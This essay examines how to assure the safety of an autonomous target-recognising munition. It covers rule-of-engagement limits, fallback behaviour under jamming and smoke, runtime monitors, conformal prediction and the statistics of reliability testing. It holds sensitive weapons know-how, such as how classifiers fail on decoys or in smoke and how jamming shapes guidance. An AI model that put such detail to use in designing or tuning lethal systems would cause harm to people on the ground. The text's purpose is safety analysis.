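Rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops may use force, contain some constraints that are easy to enforce in software and some that are hard. "No attacks north of the river after 1800" could be translated almost directly into code. "Attack only vehicles showing hostile intent" is harder to encode because intent depends on context, and soldiers who see the same vehicle may disagree about it. The legal rule of proportionality is harder still, because it forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and no sensor measures either the harm or the advantage.

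A commander can make the judgement before launch and express the result as limits that the munition can measure. After studying the area, the commander might allow one attack within a specified two-kilometre square in the next 40 minutes. The monitor can enforce these limits, but it cannot determine whether the judgement still holds if a column of refugees has entered the square half an hour later. Shorter time limits reduce this risk but give the munition less time to find a target.

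Another approach is to write some of the rules into software. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) includes "rule-of-engagement enforcement logic" among the things that armed forces could change without altering hardware. This would let them update a monitor when orders change. But the Simplex argument depends on engineers verifying the monitor and then leaving it unchanged. If staff officers can edit its rules, the safety case must also cover the editing, including errors such as entering "north" instead of "south". Restricting officers to a few verified settings, such as boundaries, times and counts, would make their edits much easier to check, though these settings still couldn't express a rule about hostile intent.

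## What should the weapon do when sensors, links or surroundings degrade?

When a monitor blocks an attack, the munition is still in the air with a live warhead and a draining battery. A system's fallback behaviour is what it does once it can no longer operate within its constraints or its design domain. A self-driving car with a failing camera can usually pull over and stop at the roadside, where it is fairly safe. The winged munition cannot stop in the air and will come down when its battery runs out, so every option ends with explosives on the ground or with an explosion.

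A condition is degraded when a sensor, link, position fix or the surroundings are worse than the design assumes. An army may have bought an autonomous weapon precisely to operate in such conditions. For example, an army that expects jamming wants a munition that can find targets without a radio link. If the munition aborts whenever it loses the link, the enemy can stop it by jamming.

The safety method of McDermid and colleagues requires developers to plan safe responses to failures such as lost communications. It also has a separate phase for operation outside the intended domain when handing control back to a person is impractical. Developers choose which response to use.

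### Jamming in Ukraine

Public measurements of how weapons perform under jamming are rare. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports one by journalists at the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua, who counted bomb craters on satellite images. Near Selidovo in June 2025, they found 704 craters, 285 of them outside fields, which is 1.3 times the roughly 218 expected if the bombs had fallen at random. On part of the Huliaipole front between May and July 2026, this ratio ranged from nearly 2 to 3.5. The journalists attribute the improvement to better satellite antennas that resist jamming.

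The comparison is rough because the journalists did not know the bombs' intended targets, and the two stretches of front may have had targets in different kinds of places. The bombs steer by satellite, so the craters are not evidence about learned target recognition, but they do suggest that the effect of jamming can change a lot within a year. Accuracy fell slightly between May and July, which the journalists think may reflect Ukrainian jammers adapting. A safety case that uses last year's trials to estimate how often signals are lost could be out of date before the munition reaches a unit.

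The public evidence on terminal guidance is mostly statements by users and makers. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian news report that draws on Business Insider, cites drone regiment analyst Dmytro Zhluktenko as saying that many Ukrainian drones now have a "target lock". The operator finds and marks a target, and software then tracks it and steers the drone to impact, even if the video and command links fail. On one strike drone, the Hornet, the satellite link can drop out during a steep dive or a sharp manoeuvre. Designers should therefore expect to lose the link in the last seconds of an attack, when an operator might want to call it off.

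The same report describes similar products from several companies. It also reports a Ukrainian defence ministry claim that technology can automate up to 95% of the cycle of intercepting enemy drones, which is a share of the work rather than a success rate. A safety case would need to include how often a lock ended on the wrong object, and neither the companies nor the ministry gives that figure.

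Claims about Russian drones are no better supported. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, relays a Ukrainian adviser's warning that these drones can now navigate by stored pictures of the terrain, so they depend less on satellite signals. In UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, the presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov claims that jamming over Kyiv has blocked satellite navigation and radio control, and that drones on autonomous guidance now hit the city practically "at random". This is one official's interpretation of an attack in December 2026, and nobody has published the intended targets. If he is right, the drones still exploded in the city, and jamming only made it harder to predict where.

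Armies can also protect the link from jamming by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which has no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20%. Where a cable is practical, the operator stays in contact, which removes one reason for autonomy.

### Carry on or end the attack?

Classical safety engineering has a system halt when it meets conditions outside those that engineers validated. Sofia and colleagues, writing for the Munich research institute fortiss in August 2026, argue that in defence it is often preferable to keep operating in a degraded state, because inaction can itself be a mission failure. They therefore want systems that can adjust how much risk they accept during operation.

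Their argument covers defence systems in general, but it is much stronger for some than for others. A radio relay running at half capacity endangers hardly anyone, but a munition that has become worse at recognising tractors may kill a farmer. Adjusting the accepted risk in flight is particularly worrying. Suppose smoke lowers the classifier's scores, so that few vehicles reach the munition's threshold of 0.95. Software that lowered the threshold to 0.8 would find more tanks, but it would also let through more mistakes just when the classifier was making the most. A commander can reasonably accept a higher chance of losing the munition, but whether to accept a higher chance of killing bystanders is a separate decision. Somebody should make that decision before launch, for each condition, so that the safety case can cover it.

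The white paper also supports part of the opposing case. Sofia and colleagues want autonomous systems to be able to abort a mission on their own when communications fail. They want fallback behaviour to be cautious by default and to hand control back to the operator when the link or the system's confidence returns. They acknowledge that the simulation-based tests they describe do not yet cover jamming, false signals or the loss of sensors.

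The best reason to end the attack when conditions degrade is that the safety evidence may no longer apply. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that safety claims depend on the stated design domain, so they can't be assumed to hold outside it. Developers who measured one false nomination per 10,000 non-targets in clear air, for example, don't know the rate in smoke until they measure it there. American policy similarly requires a weapon to stop or seek further input if it cannot keep to its limits.

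The strength of this reason depends on what the munition has lost. A broken radio link does not affect the camera, so the evidence about the classifier still applies, and only the operator's check is missing. If the operator would have caught 98% of false nominations, losing that check makes a mistaken attack 50 times as likely. But if the operator had already approved a particular vehicle, most of the checking is done, and finishing a dive with a few seconds left is fairly easy to defend. Smoke is harder to deal with. It makes the classifier less reliable and degrades the picture the operator would use to correct it, so even a perfect link may not help much.

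### The hazards of each fallback

After ending an attack, the munition still has to go somewhere, so the fallback must also define what it does next. Designers can choose from at least seven behaviours, each of which creates its own hazard.

| Fallback | What it depends on | Hazard it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Abort the dive | Enough height and time to turn away | An abort that comes too late moves the impact to a place nobody has checked |
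| Loiter and wait | Battery, and a reliable position | The munition drifts out of its area, or runs out of power over a village |
| Return to the unit | Battery, position and a clear route | A live warhead flies over friendly troops and towns |
| Disarm and come down | A mechanism that reliably makes the warhead safe | If the mechanism fails, a farmer or a child may find a live warhead |
| Self-destruct | Knowledge of who is underneath | The blast and fragments hit people on the ground |
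| Continue to an approved target | A tracker that stays on the same object | The tracker switches to a tractor nearby, or a family arrives and nobody can call off the attack |
| Ask the operator | A working link and enough time | The operator approves in haste, or no answer comes |

Some of these hazards arise from the same fault that triggered the fallback. A munition loitering without satellite navigation has to estimate its movement from its own sensors. If it misjudges the wind by 2 metres per second, its circle will drift 1,200 metres in ten minutes. Returning home has the same weakness over a longer distance. Asking the operator takes time, and at 40 metres per second, a five-second wait brings the munition 200 metres closer to the object. Designers must therefore specify what it does if no answer arrives before the last point at which it can turn away.

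"Continuing to an approved target" needs the most careful definition. It should mean continuing to the individual vehicle that the operator saw, and only if the tracker has followed it without a break. If the vehicle drives behind a barn and something of similar size comes out on the other side, the approval should lapse, because the munition would otherwise be selecting a new target under the old approval.

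In practice, designers will chain several fallbacks. For the example munition, planners could choose an empty field as a disposal point before launch. After an abort, the munition would loiter briefly in case the problem cleared, then fly to the disposal point, disarm and land. Planners would need to check that the field was still empty and that the munition always kept enough battery to get there against the wind.

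### Noticing that the design domain has gone

A fallback only works if something triggers it. The simplest trigger is a sensor health check, which detects signs such as a camera sending the same image twice, a processor overheating or a patch of the picture that never changes. It can only catch faults that leave a sign engineers thought to look for, so a lens that slowly mists over may pass every check.

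Cross-checks compare two sensors that measure the same thing. If the satellite receiver and the camera navigation disagree by 300 metres, at least one is wrong, although the munition may not be able to tell which. A cross-check assumes that the two will not fail together. Smoke would degrade both camera navigation and target recognition, so agreement between two systems that use the same camera is weak evidence that either is right.

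Another approach uses the classifier's own scores. A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of correct answers, so that 95% of the objects scoring 0.95 for "armoured vehicle" are armoured vehicles. Temperature scaling is a common correction for scores that are too high. It divides the raw numbers by a constant, which developers choose using labelled images, and then converts the results into scores. Dividing the earlier raw numbers of 4 and 1 by 2 reduces the score for an armoured vehicle from about 0.95 to e² / (e² + e^0.5), or about 0.82.

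Calibration depends on the objects a weapon encounters resembling the calibration sample, including in how common each kind is. Suppose developers calibrate a munition on equal numbers of tanks and non-targets, and tanks outnumber non-targets by 19 to 1 among objects scoring 0.95. The munition then searches farmland with one tank for every 200 non-targets. Even if every object looks like its counterparts in the sample, the ratio of tanks to non-targets at that score is now 19 to 200, so only about 9% of those objects are tanks.

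### Detecting unfamiliar images

A monitor can check whether an image looks like the training data instead of relying on the classifier's score. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. A simple version measures properties such as brightness in every training image, finds the range that covers nearly all of the images, and rejects any new image outside it. More elaborate versions compare the network's internal values with those that training images produced. All of these versions depend on the images that the classifier gets wrong differing from the training images in whatever the monitor measures.

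In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds runways in images from landing aircraft. One compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach. A second checked brightness, colour saturation and two measures of image detail. A third looked for unusual values in the network's final layer.

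On 2,212 ordinary test images, the network alone was wrong on 20.2%. With all three monitors, errors got through on 10.5% of images, but the monitors also rejected correct answers on 31.1%. Together the monitors discarded about 41% of all images, and discarding that many at random would have cut the errors to about 12%. The network was still wrong on nearly 18% of the images they accepted.

The image-property monitor did better at recognising bad conditions than at recognising individual errors. These are its results when the researchers altered the images artificially:

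| Condition | Errors without a monitor | Errors that got through | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fog | 29.3% of images | 1.2% | 66.6% |
| Strong defocus blur | 61.6% | 0.0% | 38.4% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% |

In heavy fog it rejected almost everything, which would be acceptable for a munition not meant to attack in fog. It accepted most images with medium frosted blur, which resembles looking through frosted glass, although the network was making nearly twice as many errors as usual. The position monitor could not have helped, because blurring an image does not change where the aircraft is. Dario and colleagues used a deliberately simple detector to illustrate the approach, so better figures are possible. They still conclude that their monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

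Hodge and colleagues report that the hardest unfamiliar inputs to detect are those close to the training data. For the munition, a new type of harvester would be harder to detect as unfamiliar than fog, because it resembles both the harvesters and the tanks in the training images. They also warn against equating "unfamiliar" with "unsafe". They give the example of a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings, whose network may become uncertain under a black ceiling even though the colour has no bearing on avoiding collisions. If a detector grounded the munition over every oddly coloured field, its users would soon turn down its sensitivity.

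### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee. Instead of one label, it gives a set of labels that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. It works in four steps:

1. Take 999 labelled images that played no part in training.
2. For each, calculate how badly the classifier did, as 1 minus its score for the correct label.
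3. Sort these 999 numbers and take the 900th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new image, include every label whose number is no larger than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.7, an object gets every label that scores at least 0.3. An object scoring 0.95 for "armoured vehicle" and 0.05 for "anything else" gets only the first label, so the munition may nominate it. An object scoring 0.6 and 0.4 gets both labels, so the munition treats it as undecided.

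If the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, its number is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest, in which case the correct label is in the set. This guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, although a poor classifier will leave many objects undecided. The proof depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new image in among the calibration images would not change the probabilities. Smoke breaks that assumption if the calibration images were clear.

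The guarantee is also an average over all images. *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a target of 90%. Coverage, the share of sets containing the correct label, averaged about 90% across 300 classes of object but was only 66% in the worst class. If tractors were that class, the munition could meet its overall target while leaving the correct label out of the set for about a third of tractors.

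Developers can avoid this by calibrating on non-targets alone. A false nomination then occurs only when the set leaves out the correct label, "anything else", so the method directly limits the rate of false nominations. Guaranteeing a rate of at most one in 10,000 non-targets, however, takes at least 9,999 labelled non-targets. With fewer, the cut-off becomes infinite, every set contains both labels and the munition never nominates anything. A guarantee for smoke would take another 9,999 non-targets seen in smoke, and a guarantee for tractors in smoke would take 9,999 examples of tractors in smoke.

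Experiments confirm that the guarantee fails under distribution shift. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes an ImageNet experiment that used 1,000 clean images for calibration and artificially altered versions of 49,000 others for testing. The standard method fell short of its promised coverage on the altered images. Methods that allow for a limited amount of shift did better, but they also got worse as the alterations grew more severe. Allowing for more shift makes the sets larger, so the munition would leave more objects undecided and attack less often. Octadion and colleagues also ran their method on altered images, but only as a stress test, and they make no claim about coverage there. The known corrections need information that a munition over a smoky field would usually lack, such as how common each class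 is in the new images, or correct labels that arrive during use.

### Rules for the example munition

Engineers can combine these methods into a set of rules that they fix before launch. The rules below are for a version of the munition that needs the operator's approval for each vehicle.

| Condition | Detection | Permitted functions | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link lost before approval | No valid message for two seconds | Fly, search and record nominations | Loiter for five minutes, then go to the disposal point |
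| Link lost after approval | The same | Attack that vehicle, if the track is unbroken and every limit is met | Abort if the track breaks, then go to the disposal point |
| Satellite position jammed or false | Disagreement with motion sensors or camera navigation | Fly with a growing error margin; attack only while the margin fits inside the area | Leave for the disposal point while it is still possible to find |
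| Smoke or fog | Low contrast and few edges over several images | Fly and navigate, but make no nominations | Try a clearer part of the area, then go to the disposal point |
| Camera frozen or blocked | Repeated images, or a patch that never changes | Fly by satellite and motion sensors | Go to the disposal point |
| Two or more of these at once | Any combination of the above | Fly | Go to the disposal point at once |

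An army that bought the munition to find and attack targets without a link would object to the first row. It could change that row to permit attacks, but the safety case would then have to rely on the classifier, the tracker and the other limits, without the operator's check. The last row is strict because bad conditions tend to occur together, as when heavy fighting produces both smoke and jamming.

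### Why an average is not enough

Suppose smoke raises the false nomination rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. With 200 non-targets per sortie and independent errors, the chance of at least one false nomination is

1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.181,

or about 18%, compared with 2% in clear air. If one sortie in ten takes place in smoke, the average is

0.9 × 0.0198 + 0.1 × 0.181 ≈ 0.036,

or 3.6%. Smoky sorties contribute 0.018 of that, so about half of the sorties with a false nomination come from a tenth of the flights.

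The average is nearly twice the clear-air figure and a fifth of the figure for smoke, so it describes neither condition. It also depends on the operational profile, which is how often different situations occur in real use. If half of all sorties in a battle take place in smoke, the average rises to about 10%, although the munition is the same. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a close parallel with real images. When 10% of the inputs were corrupted, standard conformal prediction still reached its 90% target on average, but it fell short on the inputs where the classifier was least reliable.

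Averaging can also lead officials to the wrong decision. Suppose, as before, that safeguards stop 95% of the resulting attacks and that each of the rest kills someone. In clear air the chance of a fatal attack is just under 1 in 1,000, which is a serious risk under MIL-STD-882E. The average is about 1 in 560 and the figure for smoke is about 1 in 110, both of which are high risks. A safety case built on the average would therefore rate the munition as high-risk everywhere. With separate claims for each condition, officials could consider approving it for clear air and forbid attacks in smoke.

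That decision depends on the munition recognising smoke. If it recognises nine smoky sorties in ten and makes no nominations on them, the average chance of a false nomination falls back to about 2%, but the chance is still 18% on the smoky sorties it fails to recognise. The safety case therefore needs a claim about the error rate in each permitted condition, and another about how reliably the munition detects that it is outside those conditions. Five conditions that can each be good or bad make 32 combinations. If developers forbid attacks in most of these combinations, they do not have to measure the classifier's error rate there, but they still have to show that the munition recognises those combinations and reaches the disposal point.

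## How much testing would support a claim about the probability of failure?

Suppose the developers want to claim that the munition makes an unintended attack on at most one sortie in 1,000. The most direct evidence would be a long series of test sorties, flown without a warhead, in which it never does. If the true probability of failure is p and the sorties are independent, the chance of n sorties without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim at 95% confidence, the testers need enough sorties to bring that chance down to 5%:

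(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is nearly −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p. Supporting a claim of one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 sorties, or ten months at ten sorties a day, while a claim of one in a million takes about 3 million, or more than 800 years at the same rate.

If the testers allow for one failure, they have to include the chance of seeing exactly one, and the condition becomes

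(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, so n ≈ 4.7/p.

Allowing for one failure raises the number of sorties from 3,000 to 4,700, and allowing for two raises it to 6,300. The testers have to decide how many failures to permit before they start. If they keep flying after each failure until the totals look good enough, a munition that fails too often has more than a 5% chance of passing.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "95% confidence" means a system worse than the claimed limit would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through the test without a failure. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the munition is good enough.

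Live tests of expensive weapons provide far fewer trials. The US Army conducted six flight tests with Patriot interceptors in the 2016 fiscal year and intercepted all nine targets, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. Nine successes in nine attempts support a claim, at 95% confidence, that no more than 28% of intercept attempts fail.

Testers would need fewer sorties if they counted each object as a trial, but this may overstate the evidence because objects seen on the same flight share the same light, season and farms. For example, to claim one false nomination per 10,000 non-targets, the testers need 30,000 non-targets, which 150 sorties would supply at 200 each. The evidence from those sorties may be worth closer to 150 independent trials than 30,000.

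### What the count assumes

The formula assumes independent trials, but munitions with the same classifier make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, when fifty of them fly in one raid, either all fifty fail or none do. Suppose they all fail in one raid in 100, which makes the failure rate ten times the claimed limit. If the testers fly their 3,000 sorties as 60 such raids, there is a 55% chance that they will see no failures.

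Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when tests may be correlated, good results can eventually reduce a cautious assessor's confidence, unless the assessor was confident enough at the start. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found the same effect in a model of a classifier. Confidence rises at first, then falls towards zero, because a very long run of successes may only reflect a long period of easy conditions. For example, a munition may have flown perfectly all summer only because the weather was dry.

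The trials must also test one unchanged system. Retraining the classifier ends the series, because the next sortie tests a different classifier.

The tests must also present each situation as often as real use will. If a tenth of sorties take place in smoke, 3,000 representative sorties include only 300 in smoke, which on their own support an upper limit of only 1% on the probability of failure in smoke. Nobody can know in advance how much smoke the next war will produce. The Patriot tests had a related gap, because successful intercepts are no evidence of how often the system would fire on friendly aircraft, which far outnumbered enemy missiles over Iraq in 2003.

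An enemy can also change the operational profile on purpose. For example, an enemy who learns that smoke makes the munition less reliable can make more smoke. Only a limit on the failure probability in the worst condition holds however the enemy changes the profile. Showing that each of the earlier 32 combinations of conditions meets the limit of one in 1,000 would take 96,000 sorties, and the enemy could still create a condition outside the list.

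Finally, testers have to recognise each failure. If they notice only a fraction r of failures, the requirement grows to 3/(rp), so missing half of them doubles the number of sorties. On a test range the staff know what every vehicle is, but after a real strike there may be nobody to inspect the wreck. Interventions also make failures harder to recognise. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after a car brakes does not show that braking was necessary. Similarly, if the operator calls off an attack, testers have to reconstruct what the munition would have hit, and the answer depends on their model.

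### The limits of testing

Two papers from the early 1990s describe how poorly testing works for demonstrating very low failure rates. Both concerned requirements like those for airliners, whose critical systems had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that such requirements prompted their earlier paper. The requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years of flying.

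Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years, on average, for the first failure. Using three separately written programs that vote on each answer leaves testers with the same problem. If each program fails once in a million runs, independently, two fail together only about three times in a trillion. To show that joint failures really are that rare, testers would again have to measure an extremely low rate.

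Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a perfect record allows someone to predict. For an observer with no prior knowledge, after a time t₀ without failure, the chance of surviving a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this is one half. After 3,000 sorties without a failure, there is an even chance of at least one failure in the next 3,000, and about a 3% chance of one in the next 100.

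Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing goes on, because engineers first find the faults that show up often. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A good development process is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a method has succeeded on all of n past projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes.

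These results rule out testing as the main evidence for a failure rate of one in a million, the boundary of MIL-STD-882E's "improbable" level. Using testing as the main evidence for a rate of one in 1,000 is demanding but feasible if the assumptions hold.

### Using what is known beforehand

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone who wants high confidence from a short test must start with strong, scientifically grounded beliefs. Bayesian inference combines such beliefs with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Few assessors can justify one, and when tests produce almost no failures, the prior's arbitrary details can strongly affect the result.

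Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. An assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is no more than one in 10,000". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. With no failures in n sorties, the least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly one in 10,000 and the other 10% just above the limit that the developers want to claim. The confidence after testing is then

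θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ],

where θ is the prior confidence, ε is the rate it refers to, and p is the claimed limit. For a limit of one in 1,000 and a final confidence of 95%, the munition would need the following:

| Prior confidence in one in 10,000 | Failure-free sorties needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

Zhao and colleagues did this calculation for self-driving cars. To show that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, the classical method requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer needs 69 million, and one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

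The prior matters so much that an assessor who began with 95% confidence would not need to test the munition at all. But no number of sorties could support a limit below one in 10,000, because the assessor has given no reason to believe that the probability of failure is any lower.

One failure during testing raises the requirement in the top row from 830 sorties to about 7,700. This figure uses the same least-favourable reasoning and supposes nobody believes that this kind of munition could do better than one failure in a million sorties. The increase is so large because a sceptic can argue that a good munition would hardly ever have produced this failure, so the failure counts against the munition.

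The case for the munition therefore depends on the basis for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the record of similar systems, simulation, and simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. The area check is such a subsystem, so it can support the 90% for attacks outside the assigned area. But no conventional subsystem in the munition can recognise a tractor inside the area, so for that failure it is probably more honest to start from the bottom row of the table.

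Evidence from one place only partly applies to another. Suppose a car has driven its 69 million miles in one city. If its makers are 99% confident that a second city is no more dangerous, they need another 19 million miles there. If they are 80% confident, they need about 170 million, more than in the first city, because the strong prior was about the first city. An army moving the munition from one front to another would have to make the same calculation.

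A prior that is conservative for one question may not be conservative for another. The least favourable prior for whether the failure rate is below the limit can be too optimistic about whether the next 100 sorties will all go well, which a commander may care about more. Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive worst-case answers to the second kind of question in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

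Poor records can also make a cautious method produce optimistic results. Salako and Muhammad (2026) compare logs that separate false alarms from missed dangers with logs that record only "failure". If no failures have occurred, both kinds of log lead to the same result. After one failure, in one of their examples, an assessor with the detailed log needs about 10 trillion further successes to regain confidence, while an assessor with the less detailed log appears to need about a thousandth as many. The munition's test records should therefore separate nominated tractors from missed tanks.

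### Weighting errors by how often they would occur

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, developed a method that could supply some of this prior evidence. Two of them work at Dstl, which helped fund the research. They estimate the probability that a classifier mislabels the next image it receives:

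1. They divide the space of possible images into cells, each small enough that every image in it should have the same correct label. To choose the size, they measure how close together images with different labels come in the existing data.
2. They estimate how often real use produces an image in each cell. To do this they place a small hump of probability on every image collected so far and add up the humps.
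3. They generate random variations within each cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong. This measures local robustness, which is how well the classifier withstands small changes to an image.
4. They multiply each cell's error rate by its frequency, add the results, and calculate an upper limit that allows for uncertainty in the estimates.

In symbols, the overall error is λ = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + …, where w is a cell's share of real use and λ with a number is the error rate in that cell. Imagine just three groups of non-targets for the munition:

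| Non-target | Error rate | Usual share | Share in harvest week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor on grass | 0.01% | 70% | 40% |
| Tractor on mud | 0.1% | 25% | 20% |
| Harvester in dust | 2% | 5% | 40% |
| Overall error | | 0.13% | 0.82% |

The overall error is six times higher in harvest week, with the same classifier making the same mistakes.

Dong and colleagues first tried the method on points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. The average error per cell was 0.30%, but weighting cells by how often points fall in them raised it to 0.49%, because the classifier erred most where points were most common. They report an upper limit of 0.4899%, which follows from their formula only if the figures they label as variances are standard deviations. If they are variances, the limit is about 0.88%.

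Photographs have far too many cells to check, so Dong and colleagues compress each image into a few numbers, estimate the operational profile from those, and test variations around a sample of images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a team choosing between two of their networks by ordinary test error alone would have picked the one with the higher estimated operational error. The normally trained network had a test error of 8.5% and an estimated operational error of 31.5%. The second network, which they trained on deliberately altered images to make it more robust, had a test error of 16.3% and an estimated operational error of 9.7%.

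They then applied the method to two vehicles. The first was a simulated underwater robot that had to recognise six objects in a tank. Robust training reduced its average precision, a standard score for object detection, from 91.7% to 85.4%, but it also reduced the estimated operational error. The second was a real wheeled robot that read five traffic signs. Robust training cut its average precision from 98.8% to 80.1% overall, and from 99% to 52% for the one-way sign. Dong and colleagues conclude that such a large loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness. They also checked the method on a medical decision tool and got results equivalent to those from 100,000 random samples.

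The method depends on seven assumptions, and a war could undermine all of them:

| Assumption | How it could fail for the munition |
|---|---|
| Images with different correct labels are a measurable distance apart | From far away, a tank and a tractor may be almost the same few pixels |
| The collected images match the operational profile | They come from last summer, or from another front |
| All images in a cell have the same correct label | The cells are too large, and some contain both tanks and tractors |
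| The classifier beats random guessing in every cell | A well-made decoy fools it nearly every time |
| All images within a cell are equally likely | Dust and haze change images in particular ways |
| The estimates for different cells are independent | One network and one set of images lie behind them all |
| Most of the uncertainty comes from testing only a sample of cells | The operational profile is the biggest unknown |

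Dong and colleagues acknowledge that several of these are hard to justify, but doubt that any equally rigorous method needs less. The fourth matters because, where a cell contains no labelled image, they take the classifier's majority answer as correct. If the classifier is consistently wrong there, the method counts its errors as successes. Random variations of known photographs also won't produce a model of harvester that nobody has photographed. The method therefore provides better evidence about familiar objects than about unfamiliar ones.

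### Simulation, experiments, searches and proofs

Simulation can easily supply the required number of trials. A hundred computers, each simulating one sortie a minute, would finish 3 million in three weeks. According to Zhao and colleagues, the self-driving car company Waymo had driven over 20 million autonomous miles on real roads and simulated more than 10 billion by 2020.

But some real failures have causes that the simulator leaves out, such as a kind of glare that nobody modelled. Three million simulated sorties without a failure provide no evidence about how often these occur. Unless the developers have other grounds for believing such failures are rare, they would need 3 million real sorties without one to show that the rate is below one in a million.

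Dong and colleagues accept simulation if developers can justify its fidelity, cover enough scenarios and do some real testing to validate it. For the munition, engineers could fly real sorties, recreate the same scenes in the simulator, and compare the classifier's scores for each object. They could not usefully compare errors, because 150 real sorties would yield only about three false nominations. They would have to compare ordinary scores and assume that a simulator that reproduces those also reproduces the rare, dangerous ones.

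A designed experiment uses real sorties more efficiently. Testers plan flights so that every condition appears equally often in combination with the others, instead of waiting for smoke to occur. If they fly each of the 32 combinations ten times, half of the 320 sorties take place in smoke and half in clear air, with 32,000 non-targets in each. At the earlier rates, they would expect about 32 false nominations in smoke and three in clear air, a difference that is hard to miss unless the errors are heavily clustered. The experiment shows which conditions matter, but to estimate a failure rate for a war, testers must still weight each condition by how often it will occur.

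Importance sampling applies the same weighting to rare failures. Suppose testers fly 2,000 sorties, half of them in smoke, and record 20 failures in smoke and two in clear air. The raw failure rate is 1.1%. If a tenth of real sorties take place in smoke, the weighted estimate is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.2%, or 0.38%. If the army then fights in smoke half the time, the correct estimate is 1.1%.

Testers can use splitting to look for even rarer failures. They keep the tenth of their images that come closest to fooling the classifier, generate variations of those, and repeat. Reaching a one-in-a-million failure takes about six stages, because six chances of one in ten multiply to one in a million. At 1,000 images a stage, that takes 6,000 images instead of several million. Dong and colleagues use this technique within their cells. The resulting probability applies only to the kinds of variation that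 the testers chose to generate. An unrestricted search for images that fool the classifier helps testers find faults to fix, but the number of images found is not a failure rate.

Instead of sampling, formal verification tries to prove that no change to an image, up to a stated size, can alter the classifier's output. Dong and colleagues tried one verification tool on a single image for each of four small networks. It returned "unverified" every time, which means only that it found no proof. For three of the four networks, the chance of an error estimated from sampling was below one in a billion billion. The team did not try to verify the whole set of images because of the computation required.

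Verification tools have since improved, and entrants in the annual VNN-COMP competition have proved properties of this kind for some networks with millions of weights. The main limitation for the munition is still that a proof about small changes to one photograph of a tractor does not cover the same tractor from another angle, and nobody has a mathematical definition of "tractor" from which to prove the general claim. Littlewood and Strigini similarly pointed out that a proof about any software applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real world. Proofs are more useful for the area check, where engineers can write down exactly what the program should do.

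In their template for a learned sensor, Bloomfield and colleagues combine real and simulated trials with evidence about how the sensor was developed. That seems the right approach, provided the safety case states which failures each kind of evidence could have revealed, because three methods that use the same photographs may all miss the same harvester.

### Does the weapon only have to match what it replaces?

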